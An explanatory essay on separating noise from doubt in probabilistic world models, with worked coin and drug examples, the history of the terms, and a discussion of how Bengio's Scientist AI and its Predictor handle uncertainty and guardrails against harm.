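# Separating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Probabilistic World Models

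## Noise within a theory and doubt between theories

Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise within a theory, is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even for someone who knew the right theory of how it arises. Epistemic uncertainty, or doubt between theories, comes from not knowing which theory is right. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers all use the distinction, and most predictions about the world involve both kinds of uncertainty.

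Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases. A dictionary would answer the second question, but even the best available theory of coin tossing gives only probabilities for the first. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow an example from Kull and Flach about a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate and be quite unsure of it for lack of data.

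A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. The difference matters when someone can decline to answer, wait, or collect more data, because data can remove doubt but not noise. It may not matter to someone who has to bet on the next outcome right now, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge.

### What a probabilistic world model contains

A theory is a hypothesis about how data arise that assigns a probability to every possible observation. "This coin is fair" is a theory because it gives every sequence of n tosses a probability of 1/2ⁿ, whereas "there is something odd about this coin" is too vague to assign probabilities. A probabilistic world model has a collection of theories, a weight for each, and a way to turn the weighted theories into probabilities for questions about the world. The theories may be a handful of equations or different settings of a neural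 network that predicts a robot's next position from its current position and next movement.

One proposal for a safer kind of AI takes this structure quite literally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model that generates explanatory theories in proportion to their weight, and an inference machine that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. A more formal version came from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Each of their theories is a causal model, which attaches an equation to every true-or-false statement v about the world:

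v = f(parents of v, noise)

The parents of v are the other statements on which it directly depends, and the noise is a finite set of independent random bits. For example, a coin that lands heads three times in four needs two bits, and it lands heads unless both are 0. This notation separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is about how the random bits will fall, which even someone who had the right equations would not know. Epistemic uncertainty is about which set of equations holds.

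The weights come from Bayes' rule. Before any data arrive, each theory T has a prior probability P(T). After data D, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to those data:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* favours a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, a numerical form of Occam's razor that goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. Data can overcome this handicap fairly quickly. Suppose the longer theory says that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the shorter one says that the coin is fair. Each head is 1.8 times as probable under the longer theory, so twelve heads in a row multiply the odds in its favour by about 1,157,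 which is enough to make it the more probable of the two. No amount of data can rescue a theory whose prior is exactly zero, and Bengio and colleagues require a prior above zero for every causal model.

To answer a question x, the model averages the theories' predictions, using the posterior probabilities as weights. The result is the posterior predictive, a single probability for each possible answer y:

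P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | x, T), summed over all theories T

For any interesting collection of theories, nobody can compute this sum exactly, so in practice neural networks approximate it. The exact calculation is easy for two theories about a coin.

### Two coins with the same odds

In case 1, the only theory is that a coin is fair. In case 2, two theories are equally probable, as they would be if the coin came from a factory that makes only badly loaded coins, half biased toward heads and half toward tails. The probability of heads is 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B. The posterior predictive probability of heads on the next toss is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in case 2, the same as in case 1.

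Separating noise from doubt requires a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The usual choice is Shannon's entropy, which for a coin with probability p of heads is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With more than two outcomes, entropy is the sum of −q log₂ q over all outcomes, where q is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. For a coin, it is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. A coin with p = 0.9 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, as does a coin with p = 0.1.

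The total uncertainty about the next toss is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is 1 bit in both cases. The noise is the average of the entropies that the theories have separately. In case 1 that is also 1 bit, so the coin is all noise. In case 2 each theory has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the average is therefore 0.469. The remaining 0.531 bits are doubt about which way the coin is loaded. In general:

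total entropy = expected entropy within the theories + mutual information

Mutual information is just the name for the remainder, and it is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It has a second reading that may be more intuitive. As Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write it out, it equals the average distance between each theory's prediction and the pooled prediction, where "distance" means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If all the theories make the same prediction, the distance is zero and so is the doubt. (They go on to argue that these are the wrong measures.)

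If the first toss lands heads, the prediction in case 1 stays the same, because there is only one theory. In case 2, heads had probability 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B, so the theories' posteriors become 0.9 and 0.1. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The total entropy falls to 0.680 bits, with the noise unchanged at 0.469 and the doubt reduced to 0.211.

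| Situation | Probability of heads next | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Doubt (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, whatever the tosses | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Case 2, before any toss | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Case 2, after one head | 0.82 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Case 2, after two heads | 0.89 | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.030 |
| Case 2, after a head and a tail | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

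In the last row, a tail after a head exactly cancels the head's evidence, and the doubt returns to its starting value. New data lower the doubt on average, but a particular observation can raise it. After one head, the doubt is 0.211 bits. The next toss has an 82% chance of lowering it to 0.030 bits and an 18% chance of raising it to 0.531, for an average of 0.120.

The 0.531 bits also measure how much the first toss reveals about which theory is right. Before the toss, the two theories are equally probable, so the uncertainty about which is right is 1 bit. After the toss, whichever way it lands, one theory has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. The toss has therefore removed 0.531 bits. This equality holds in general, because the expected fall in entropy over the theories equals the mutual information between the theory and the outcome. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues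 (2011) built a method for choosing data on this identity in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. By this criterion, a learner should pick the experiment where the total uncertainty is high but each theory on its own leaves little uncertainty about the outcome, which is where the theories disagree most.

Three features of the arithmetic are easy to miss.

Doubt belongs to a question as well as to a state of knowledge. In case 2, before any toss, ask whether the next two tosses will match. On theory A the probability is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and on theory B it is the same. Nobody has any idea which way the coin is loaded, yet the answer "82%" contains no doubt at all, only noise. (In case 1 the answer would be 50%, so the two cases do come apart as soon as one asks about more than a single toss.)

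The noise figure is an estimate. In case 2 it did not change because both theories are equally noisy. Suppose instead that the coin is either fair or loaded to 0.9, with equal probability. The noise figure is then the average of 1 and 0.469, or 0.734 bits, which is not the true figure under either theory. If the coin is fair, a long run of tosses will push the figure up towards 1. More data can therefore raise a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, even though the coin has not changed.

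A zero in the doubt column can reflect strong evidence for one theory or a failure to consider any others. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times has enough evidence to be very close to case 1, but someone who never considered any theory except the fair one gets there without tossing the coin at all. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, observe that a learner which commits to one hypothesis has purely aleatoric uncertainty by construction, and they describe it as pretending to be fully certain about the hypothesis. Committing to one hypothesis is common practice in machine learning. A network trained in the ordinary way and used alone yields one probability for each outcome, so the formula returns zero doubt however little data the network has seen.

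### The same split with variances

When the outcome is a quantity, such as a temperature or a distance, variance is often handier than entropy. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it splits in the same manner:

total variance = mean of the theories' variances + variance of the theories' means

The total variance is the sum of the noise, which is the mean of the theories' variances, and the doubt, which is the variance of their means. With heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, case 2 has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is doubt. After one head, the total falls to 0.1476, with the noise still at 0.09 and the doubt down to 0.0576. The fraction of uncertainty that is epistemic depends on the measure chosen. Before any toss, doubt makes up 53% of the entropy but 64% of the variance.

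A regression shows what the split is good for. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the entropy and variance formulas side by side and tried the entropy version on data from a curve with uneven noise:

y = 7 sin(x) + 3 |cos(x/2)| ε

where ε is a standard normal random number. They drew 750 values of x in three clumps, around −4, 0 and 4, with few points in between. The noise is greatest at x = 0, where its variance is 9 and where data are plentiful. At x = 2.5 the noise variance is only about 0.9, but there is hardly any data.

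Suppose two equally probable curves both fit these data (the numbers for the curves are invented). At x = 0 the data fix both curves at a height of 0, so the total variance of 9 is all noise. At x = 2.5 one curve passes through 2 and the other through 6, so their means have a variance of 4, and a noise variance of 0.9 brings the total to 4.9. A researcher who takes the next measurement where the total variance is largest will choose x = 0 and learn almost nothing about which curve is right. A researcher who considers only the variance between the curves will choose x = 2.5, where a single measurement will almost settle the question.

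Depeweg and colleagues found this pattern with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights rather than fixed weights, so each setting of the weights acts as a theory. Their estimate of doubt was high where data were scarce, but total uncertainty was not a reliable guide to those regions. They then had the network choose additional data over 150 rounds and scored it by the log of the probability density it assigned to fresh test data, where higher is better. On the uneven-noise curve, choosing by doubt scored −1.79, against −1.92 for choosing by the total. The gap was wider on a simulated two-dimensional system with more complicated noise, at 1.18 against 0.57. On a third problem the scores were almost equal (−2.04 against −2.06) because doubt and the total happened to rise in the same places. Separating doubt from noise therefore matters for choosing data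 mainly when the two peak in different places.

Splitting uncertainty by variance can miss disagreement between theories that splitting it by entropy detects. Suppose two equally weighted theories both centre their prediction on 0, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 9. Their means agree, so the variance of the means is zero, and the formula attributes the entire total variance of 5 to noise. But the theories disagree about how widely the outcome will vary, so the mutual information between theory and outcome is above zero. That disagreement could matter most to someone who worries mainly about extreme outcomes.

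### Where the words come from

"Aleatoric" comes from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. The distinction is much older than this use of the words. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) traces it through a 2004 editorial by Helton and Oberkampf, who held that probability has had two uses since its formal beginnings in the late 1600s. They drew on historians, including Ian Hacking in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). From the start, people used "probability" for both the tendency of dice to fall a certain way and the degree of belief that evidence warrants.

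Engineers who assess the risk of complex systems put the distinction to practical use. They need to distinguish between a pump that fails at random at a well-measured rate and one whose failure rate nobody has measured, because testing can reduce the uncertainty only for the second. The journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* published special issues on the subject in 1996 and 2004.

Machine learning researchers used the formula before they adopted the current vocabulary. Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to measure the value of an experiment by the information it provides, and David MacKay applied the idea to neural networks in 1992. But computing an entropy over all the parameters of a large model is usually infeasible. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this in 2011 by rearranging the calculation, as in the coin example, so that it needs only entropies over outcomes. They named the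 method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and wrote of "model" and "observation" uncertainty, which later authors would call epistemic and aleatoric. They also explained why earlier methods that used only total uncertainty did poorly in classification. Those methods kept selecting points near the boundary between two classes, where the labels were noisy and there was little left to learn.

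According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, a few machine-learning researchers were using the modern terms by 2012, but three later works made them popular. Yarin Gal stated in his 2016 doctoral thesis that total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani applied those names to the BALD formula in 2017. Also in 2017, Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* applied the distinction to networks that label the parts of an image or estimate how far away things are.

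Their best-known experiment trained a network to estimate distances, using a quarter, half and then all of a set of 400 photographs. The estimated epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed (0.506, 0.521 and 0.485). When they tested the fully trained network on indoor scenes from a different collection, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed low, at 0.461. Many readers drew the rule that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. The coin that is either fair or loaded to 0.9 is a counterexample to the second half of this rule, and Bickford Smith and colleagues call the rule's implications misleading. They also object more broadly that the works that popularized the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" used each for several different quantities.

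## The case for keeping a probability on every plausible theory

A network that represents only one theory cannot express uncertainty about whether that theory is right, however little data it has seen. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, regard this as a safety problem. The core of their Scientist AI design is that an AI predicting the consequences of actions should keep every theory the evidence leaves plausible, each with its posterior probability, and average over all of them when it answers. They most want to avoid an AI that is confidently wrong about harm, as Bengio explains in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

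### How training picks a favourite

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* bases its argument on a case in which two theories explain the past data equally well, but one predicts that a proposed action is harmful. Suppose that theory A gives a 90% chance of serious harm and theory B gives 1% (the figures are invented). If the two theories have equal posterior probability, the average is 45.5%. A guardrail, which blocks actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high, would stop this action. A learner that used only theory B would estimate the probability at 1% and might let the action through.

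Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The standard method, maximum likelihood, adjusts a network until it gives the observed data the highest probability it can. Let a learner put weight w on theory A and the rest on theory B. It then gives the data D a probability of

w × P(D | A) + (1 − w) × P(D | B)

If both theories fit equally well, this sum is the same for every w, so full confidence in B scores as well as an even split. If A fits slightly better, for example by giving the data a 10% higher probability, the score is highest at w = 1, whereas Bayes' rule with equal priors would raise A only from 50% to 52%. A real network does not hold an explicit w. It settles on one explanation implicitly, and nobody can easily tell which one.

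More data of the same kind may not show which theory is right because, as Bengio points out, several causal models can fit even an infinite supply of passive observations. For example, people who take a certain supplement might be healthier because the supplement works, or because healthy people are more likely to buy it. Records of who takes it and who is healthy fit both theories equally well, but the theories predict different results from giving the supplement to everyone. A guardrail has to judge actions, so this kind of ambiguity will come up often.

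The protection that averaging gives depends on the prior. Bengio would halve a theory's prior for each extra bit of length, so two theories are "equally good" only if they are equally short and fit the data equally well. If theory A were ten bits longer than theory B, a difference of little more than one typed character, the average probability of harm would fall from 45.5% to about 1.1%, hardly more than B gives on its own. A strong preference for brevity can therefore bring back much of the overconfidence that averaging was meant to prevent.

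The length of a theory also depends on the language in which someone writes it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves the choice of language open, along with the question of whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough between theories. Bengio does see one advantage for theories that people have already published: the AI can specify them by citing them, which takes far fewer bits than writing them out. (Bengio would also reject an action if any single plausible theory predicted major harm, which is a stricter rule than averaging.)

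### Learning to sample theories

Nobody can list every theory, so the design uses amortized inference, which does the heavy computation once, while training a neural network, so that each later question needs only a quick calculation. Unlike a Bayesian neural network, this network has fixed weights. It generates theories, each made up of statements and the causal links between them, and should produce each theory with a frequency that matches its posterior probability.

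Such a generator can be trained as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Each theory's score is its prior times the likelihood of the data under that theory. Turning the scores into probabilities would require dividing by their sum over all theories, which nobody can compute. GFlowNet training avoids the sum because it needs only the proportions between scores. If theory A scores three times as high as theory B, the generator should produce A three times as often, and the training penalty reaches zero only when all such proportions are right. A learner that maximized the score could instead produce the best theory every time and leave out the others. Since the scores are calculated from the theories and existing data, further training can improve the approximation without new data.

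The approximation is weakest on plausible theories that the generator has never tried. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares finding every plausible theory to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Bengio considers three ways the approximation can go wrong. Treating an implausible theory as plausible mostly makes the system too cautious. Slightly wrong probabilities call for more training and a safety margin. Missing a plausible theory is the most dangerous error, because it can make the system confidently wrong about harm. It is also hard to detect, since the generator hardly ever samples a theory it has given a tiny probability.

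Bengio's remedies are to search more widely than the generator's current beliefs suggest and to make sure that it considers every theory in the scientific literature. The second remedy covers only theories people have already thought of. It does not help if the true theory lies outside the whole collection, a case that Bengio and colleagues exclude by assumption.

The demonstrations so far are small. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by February 2025 researchers had used these methods only on theories within a particular domain that were short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed efficient approximation of the posterior as future work. Wiblin notes in a summary of an interview with Bengio that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive and that LawZero has raised about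 $35 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes a system that its makers are still building. The case for the design is therefore mainly theoretical, since nobody has yet trained a full-scale version to compare with an ordinary network.

### What the 2026 Predictor promises

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the July 2026 paper, describes a component called the Predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns one number, Q(y | x). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

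The estimate Q(y | x) should approximate P_n(y | x), the posterior predictive after n observations. Bengio and colleagues require any future implementation to use a training objective that is zero when Q matches P_n on every query and positive otherwise. They do not supply a finished algorithm.

The proposal also calls for most training text to be entered as a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. Only measurements, program outputs and proofs would count as facts. The Predictor would then have to reason about whether each claim is true. For example, a thousand web pages asserting that the Earth is flat would be evidence about the people who wrote them.

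The paper's answer to overconfidence is a property called epistemic caution: the Predictor should not be nearly certain where the posterior is not. For a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every value of ρ, the Predictor's failure rate on the queries it will receive in use shrinks to zero as training continues.

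In a short proof, Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training proceeds, Q comes within an ever smaller distance δ of P_n on all but a vanishing share of queries. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P_n, so once δ is smaller than ρ/2, all the failures fall within that vanishing share. The proof is valid but rests almost entirely on the assumption, and it is hard to establish whether training a real network converges in this way. The proof also gives no rate of convergence, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how much computing would bring failures below one in a million.

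Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some rare queries may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training, because the guarantee applies to shares of queries rather than to each query. Their paper's scope also excludes adversarial queries, which someone might choose because the Predictor gets them wrong.

Epistemic caution restricts only confident answers. A Predictor that returned 0.5 for everything would never fail the test, but it would fail the separate requirement to approach P_n. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge, but says people can trust it when it is highly confident.

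That trust has a limit, because the Predictor is judged against the posterior rather than the world. If the data are scarce or misleading, P_n can assign 99% to a false claim, and a Predictor that repeats the 99% still counts as cautious. The paper's main safety theorem does not cover this case, because it bounds only the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors line up across many queries in a way that allows a harmful outcome. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to identify a given hazard, which is most of the problem for a new chemical that hardly anyone has tested.

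### What an answer of 0.5 leaves out

Averaging over theories protects against relying on a single wrong one, but the averaged probability doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is noise and how much is doubt. The Predictor might return 0.5 for heads on either coin from the previous section, the fair one or the one from the factory that makes only loaded coins. It might also return 0.5 when asked whether a certain digit of pi, far beyond any that people have computed, is odd.

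| Question | Exact posterior | Noise (bits) | Doubt (bits) | What would improve the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the fair coin land heads? | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Nothing the theory allows for |
| Will the factory coin land heads? | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.531 | Tossing that coin |
| Is the digit of pi odd? | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | More computing |

The design's other outputs do not supply the missing information. Under the rule that Bengio and colleagues define, the full system withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the probability of harm too far. A harmless question would therefore still get 0.5, however high the Predictor's epistemic uncertainty is. They also describe a classifier that returns "Unknown" when a probability is close to neither 0 nor 1, so it would return "Unknown" for all three questions.

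Keeping a probability on every plausible theory matters more when the design leaves people to decide whether to run an experiment. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Its proposed system would average their predictions without trying to run an experiment that might decide between them. This is deliberate, to avoid building an AI that intervenes in the world to satisfy its curiosity. But people then have to notice that an experiment would help, and an averaged probability of 0.5 alone doesn't show that.

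### Picking out the limits of computing

The digit of pi is the easiest of the three to separate. It involves no noise and no rival theory of arithmetic, so the exact posterior is 0 or 1, and the Predictor stays at 0.5 only because it lacks enough computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this "computational uncertainty" and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty because more computation can reduce it without more data.

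Bengio and colleagues handle this by allowing questions about the posterior itself, such as whether P_n(y | x) lies between 0.4 and 0.6. That question has a definite answer once the prior and the data are fixed. A well-trained Predictor should assign "yes" a probability near 1 for both coins and near 0 for the digit, even though it cannot determine whether the digit's posterior is 0 or 1.

Bengio and colleagues would use the same idea to set safety margins. Suppose that the Predictor's answer is within 0.02 of the posterior on nearly all queries, and that a guardrail may approve an action only if the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05. The guardrail should then approve the action only if the Predictor's answer is below 0.03. This works only if the 0.02 error bound can be measured, and they leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

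### Telling the two coins apart

Questions about the posterior can't distinguish the fair coin from the factory coin, because 0.5 is the right answer for both. Three additions to the output could distinguish them, and the design already has most of the parts they need.

**Follow-up questions.** The Predictor accepts any context, so a user can ask how likely heads would be if the previous toss had landed heads. The answer should stay at 0.5 for the fair coin and rise to 0.82 for the factory coin. More generally, if the tosses are independent once the theory is known,

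variance due to doubt = P(two heads in a row) − P(heads)²

For the factory coin this is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which matches the variance formula, and for the fair coin it is 0. The method needs a second event that follows the same unknown law with independent noise, which is easy to find for coins but harder for the weather on a particular day. It also needs accurate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues concede that a real Predictor will never be perfectly consistent, and an error of 0.05 in each of the two probabilities could raise the measured doubt about the fair coin from 0 to almost 0.10.

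In the 2026 framework, each causal model is a true-or-false variable with a posterior probability. For a loaded coin, the system could therefore report "loaded toward heads: weight 0.5, prediction 0.9; loaded toward tails: weight 0.5, prediction 0.1", and anyone could calculate the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from those numbers. The basic query language covers statements about the world but not causal models, although Bengio and colleagues say it could be extended to them. A more awkward problem is that two differently written programs can describe the same model. Both then count as true, so the weights add up to more than 1, and someone has to group the duplicates before doing the calculation.

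Limited computing power can also distort the weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that an approximate system will underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. For large molecules, it would give more weight to the approximations of chemistry than to the equations of quantum physics. This is sensible for getting answers, but it means a theory can have a low weight because it is hard to compute with, even if there is no evidence against it.

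The 2025 proposal does include a direct estimate of doubt, but its purpose is to suggest useful experiments. The system would draw a theory from the posterior, draw an outcome from that theory, and take the logarithm of the outcome's probability under the theory divided by its average probability across the posterior. For the factory coin, an outcome that agrees with the loading scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.848 bits, and one that goes against it scores −2.322 bits. The first happens nine times in ten, so the average score is 0.531 bits, which is the mutual information. A second network would learn to predict this average for any proposed experiment. In principle, the designers could attach the same estimate to ordinary answers.

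**Sampled explanations.** The Predictor's companion, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, answers the question using each of several sets of statements, and averages the answers. Bengio and colleagues propose letting users see the statements. If users also saw the separate answers before averaging, a wide spread would suggest that the explanations conflict. But a small sample can miss a minority view. Ten independent draws will miss an explanation with a weight of 5% about 60% of the time.

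The spread is also ambiguous, because the Explainer's statements need not be whole theories. One set of statements might include the claim that the fair coin left the thumb heads up and turned over exactly ten times before it landed flat, which would make heads almost certain. Another set might include eleven turns instead, which would make tails almost certain. The separate answers for the fair coin would then lie near 0 and 1, and the uncertainty listed as pure noise in the table above would look like doubt. Interpreting the spread correctly requires deciding whether the number of turns is part of the theory or part of the noise.

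## The view that the distinction depends on the model

Some engineers and machine-learning researchers think an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic only relative to a model, a set of measured variables and an observer. For example, someone modeling a coin toss chooses whether the theory includes the number of turns the coin makes in the air or treats it as noise, and nothing about the coin determines that choice.

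In engineering, the standard statement of this view is Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) otherwise. The label therefore depends partly on what the modeller can do. A pump's time of failure might be aleatory for an engineer who has only failure records, and partly epistemic for one who can X-ray the casing.

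Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same argument about machine learning. They describe a learning problem by its possible inputs, its possible outcomes, the hypotheses the learner may choose from and the probability distribution behind the data. The distinction is clear enough when all of these are fixed, but changing them can change which uncertainty counts as aleatoric and which as epistemic. In their example, two classes overlap when the learner measures only one feature, so some cases stay uncertain however much data arrive. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes this aleatoric uncertainty. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty increases.

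### A drug and a marker

Suppose half of all patients carry a genetic marker. Carriers respond to a drug 90% of the time and other patients 10% of the time, so the overall response rate is 50%.

A doctor who has never heard of the marker can model each patient as responding with probability 0.5. Ordinary patient records will fit this model, however many the doctor collects, and under it the uncertainty about the next patient is 1 bit, all of it noise. A doctor who knows about the marker also gives an untested patient a probability of 0.5, so the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but only 0.469 bits of it are noise. A test for the marker would remove the other 0.531 bits.

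These are the same numbers as for the factory coin, but the ignorance is of a different kind. Nobody knew which theory of the coin was right, whereas the second doctor knows the right theory of the drug and is missing a fact about one patient, a hidden state. The 0.531 bits are epistemic if the word means any uncertainty that further knowledge would remove, but not if it means only doubt between theories.

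One way to tell the two apart is to ask whose data would help predict a patient's response. Suppose the marker is irrelevant to another drug, and either 90% of all patients respond to it or 10% do, with equal probability. One patient's response raises the next patient's probability of responding from 0.5 to 0.82, as one head did for the factory coin. With the marker drug, one patient's response leaves the probability for an unrelated patient at 0.5, so to make a better prediction the doctor has to test that patient for the marker or find out how that patient responded last time.

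This matters for predictions about groups. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misclassifies it may overlook the dependence. The probability that ten unrelated patients all fail to respond is

marker drug: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

drug with an unknown response rate: 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.174

An analyst who treated doubt about the theory as independent noise would underestimate the chance of total failure by a factor of almost 180. Engineers care because, instead of patients, they may have ten backup pumps of the same untested design, and the same error can occur.

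Sometimes the uncertainty cannot be divided between the theory and the hidden state. Suppose doctors know that a marker matters but not in which direction, so that carriers respond 90% of the time and others 10%, or the reverse, with equal probability. Learning the right theory does not help with an untested patient, because both theories give a 0.5 probability of response. Testing the patient does not help either, because a known carrier's probability is also 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Doing both removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty. The example also shows, on a small scale, the drawback that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe. Once the doctors record the marker, 0.531 bits that used to be noise become uncertainty about which theory is right, and removing that uncertainty takes a trial.

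### Definitions that disagree

Two people who use the same model can still disagree about which uncertainty is epistemic and which is aleatoric, because they define the terms differently. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, sorts the literature into nine schools of thought.

| Term | What the school takes it to mean |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | How many models the learner still thinks fit the data |
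| Epistemic | How much those models disagree about the outcome |
| Epistemic | How far the input is from the training examples |
| Epistemic | Total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty |
| Aleatoric | The risk of error that the best model of the chosen type would have even with infinite data |
| Aleatoric | The variance of the outcome at each input, leaving out errors due to too simple a model |
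| Both | Labels for what a practitioner does and does not intend to reduce |
| Neither | The sources of uncertainty matter more than the two labels |
| Neither | Each task needs its own measure of uncertainty |

The definitions conflict most clearly for a learner who has ruled out all but two models, one on which an event is certain and one on which it is impossible. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between models, measured by mutual information, this learner has the maximum, 1 bit. If it depends on how many models remain, as in the axioms that Wimmer and colleagues propose, this learner has close to zero. Their axioms give the maximum to a learner who finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, but that learner's mutual information is only 0.279 bits, so the two definitions rank the learners in opposite orders. A definition based on distance from the training data can't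 be applied to either learner without knowing where those data are.

This conflict is less deep than it looks, because it comes from giving two useful quantities the same name. Counting models measures how much is left to learn about the theory, whereas mutual information measures how much that ignorance adds to uncertainty about the next outcome. A learner that gives equal weight to two theories with opposite predictions is completely unsure of the next outcome, but will know which theory is right as soon as it sees that outcome.

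Model bias, the error that remains because every available hypothesis is too simple, causes a more persistent disagreement. Suppose that a drug works 90% of the time at a medium dose and 10% of the time at a low or high dose, with equal numbers of patients on each. A model restricted to straight lines will fit a flat line at about 37%, which implies 0.948 bits of noise for every patient, when the true figure is 0.469. Some authors count the extra 0.479 bits as aleatoric because data from more patients would not remove them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count them as epistemic, since a curved model would. They also concede that this uncertainty is very hard to measure, because the learner would have to compare whole families of hypotheses.

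The classification can also change over time. A chatbot that has to answer now can't find out what the user left out, so that uncertainty looks aleatoric. If the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, the same uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. According to the ICLR post, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made this argument about engineering models, where uncertainty is epistemic until the investigator stops asking questions, then aleatory, and epistemic again if another question comes to mind. By that standard, the 0.531 bits about the untested patient are epistemic while the laboratory is open and aleatoric after it closes. This is a reasonable way to describe what a doctor can do about the uncertainty, but it is odd for a kind of uncertainty to change in this way.

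### A random sequence and its seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of bits that looks like a record of coin tosses. The seed fixes every bit, but if the generator is well designed and the seed is drawn at random, people with different knowledge and computing power will describe their uncertainty about the next bit differently.

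| Observer | Before seeing any bits | After seeing 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the program and the seed | No uncertainty | No uncertainty |
| Knows the program; the seed has 32 bits | 1 bit of doubt | No uncertainty, after a search |
| Knows the program; the seed has 256 bits | 1 bit of doubt | Still 50%, for lack of computing power |
| Considers only the theory of a fair coin | 1 bit of noise | 1 bit of noise |

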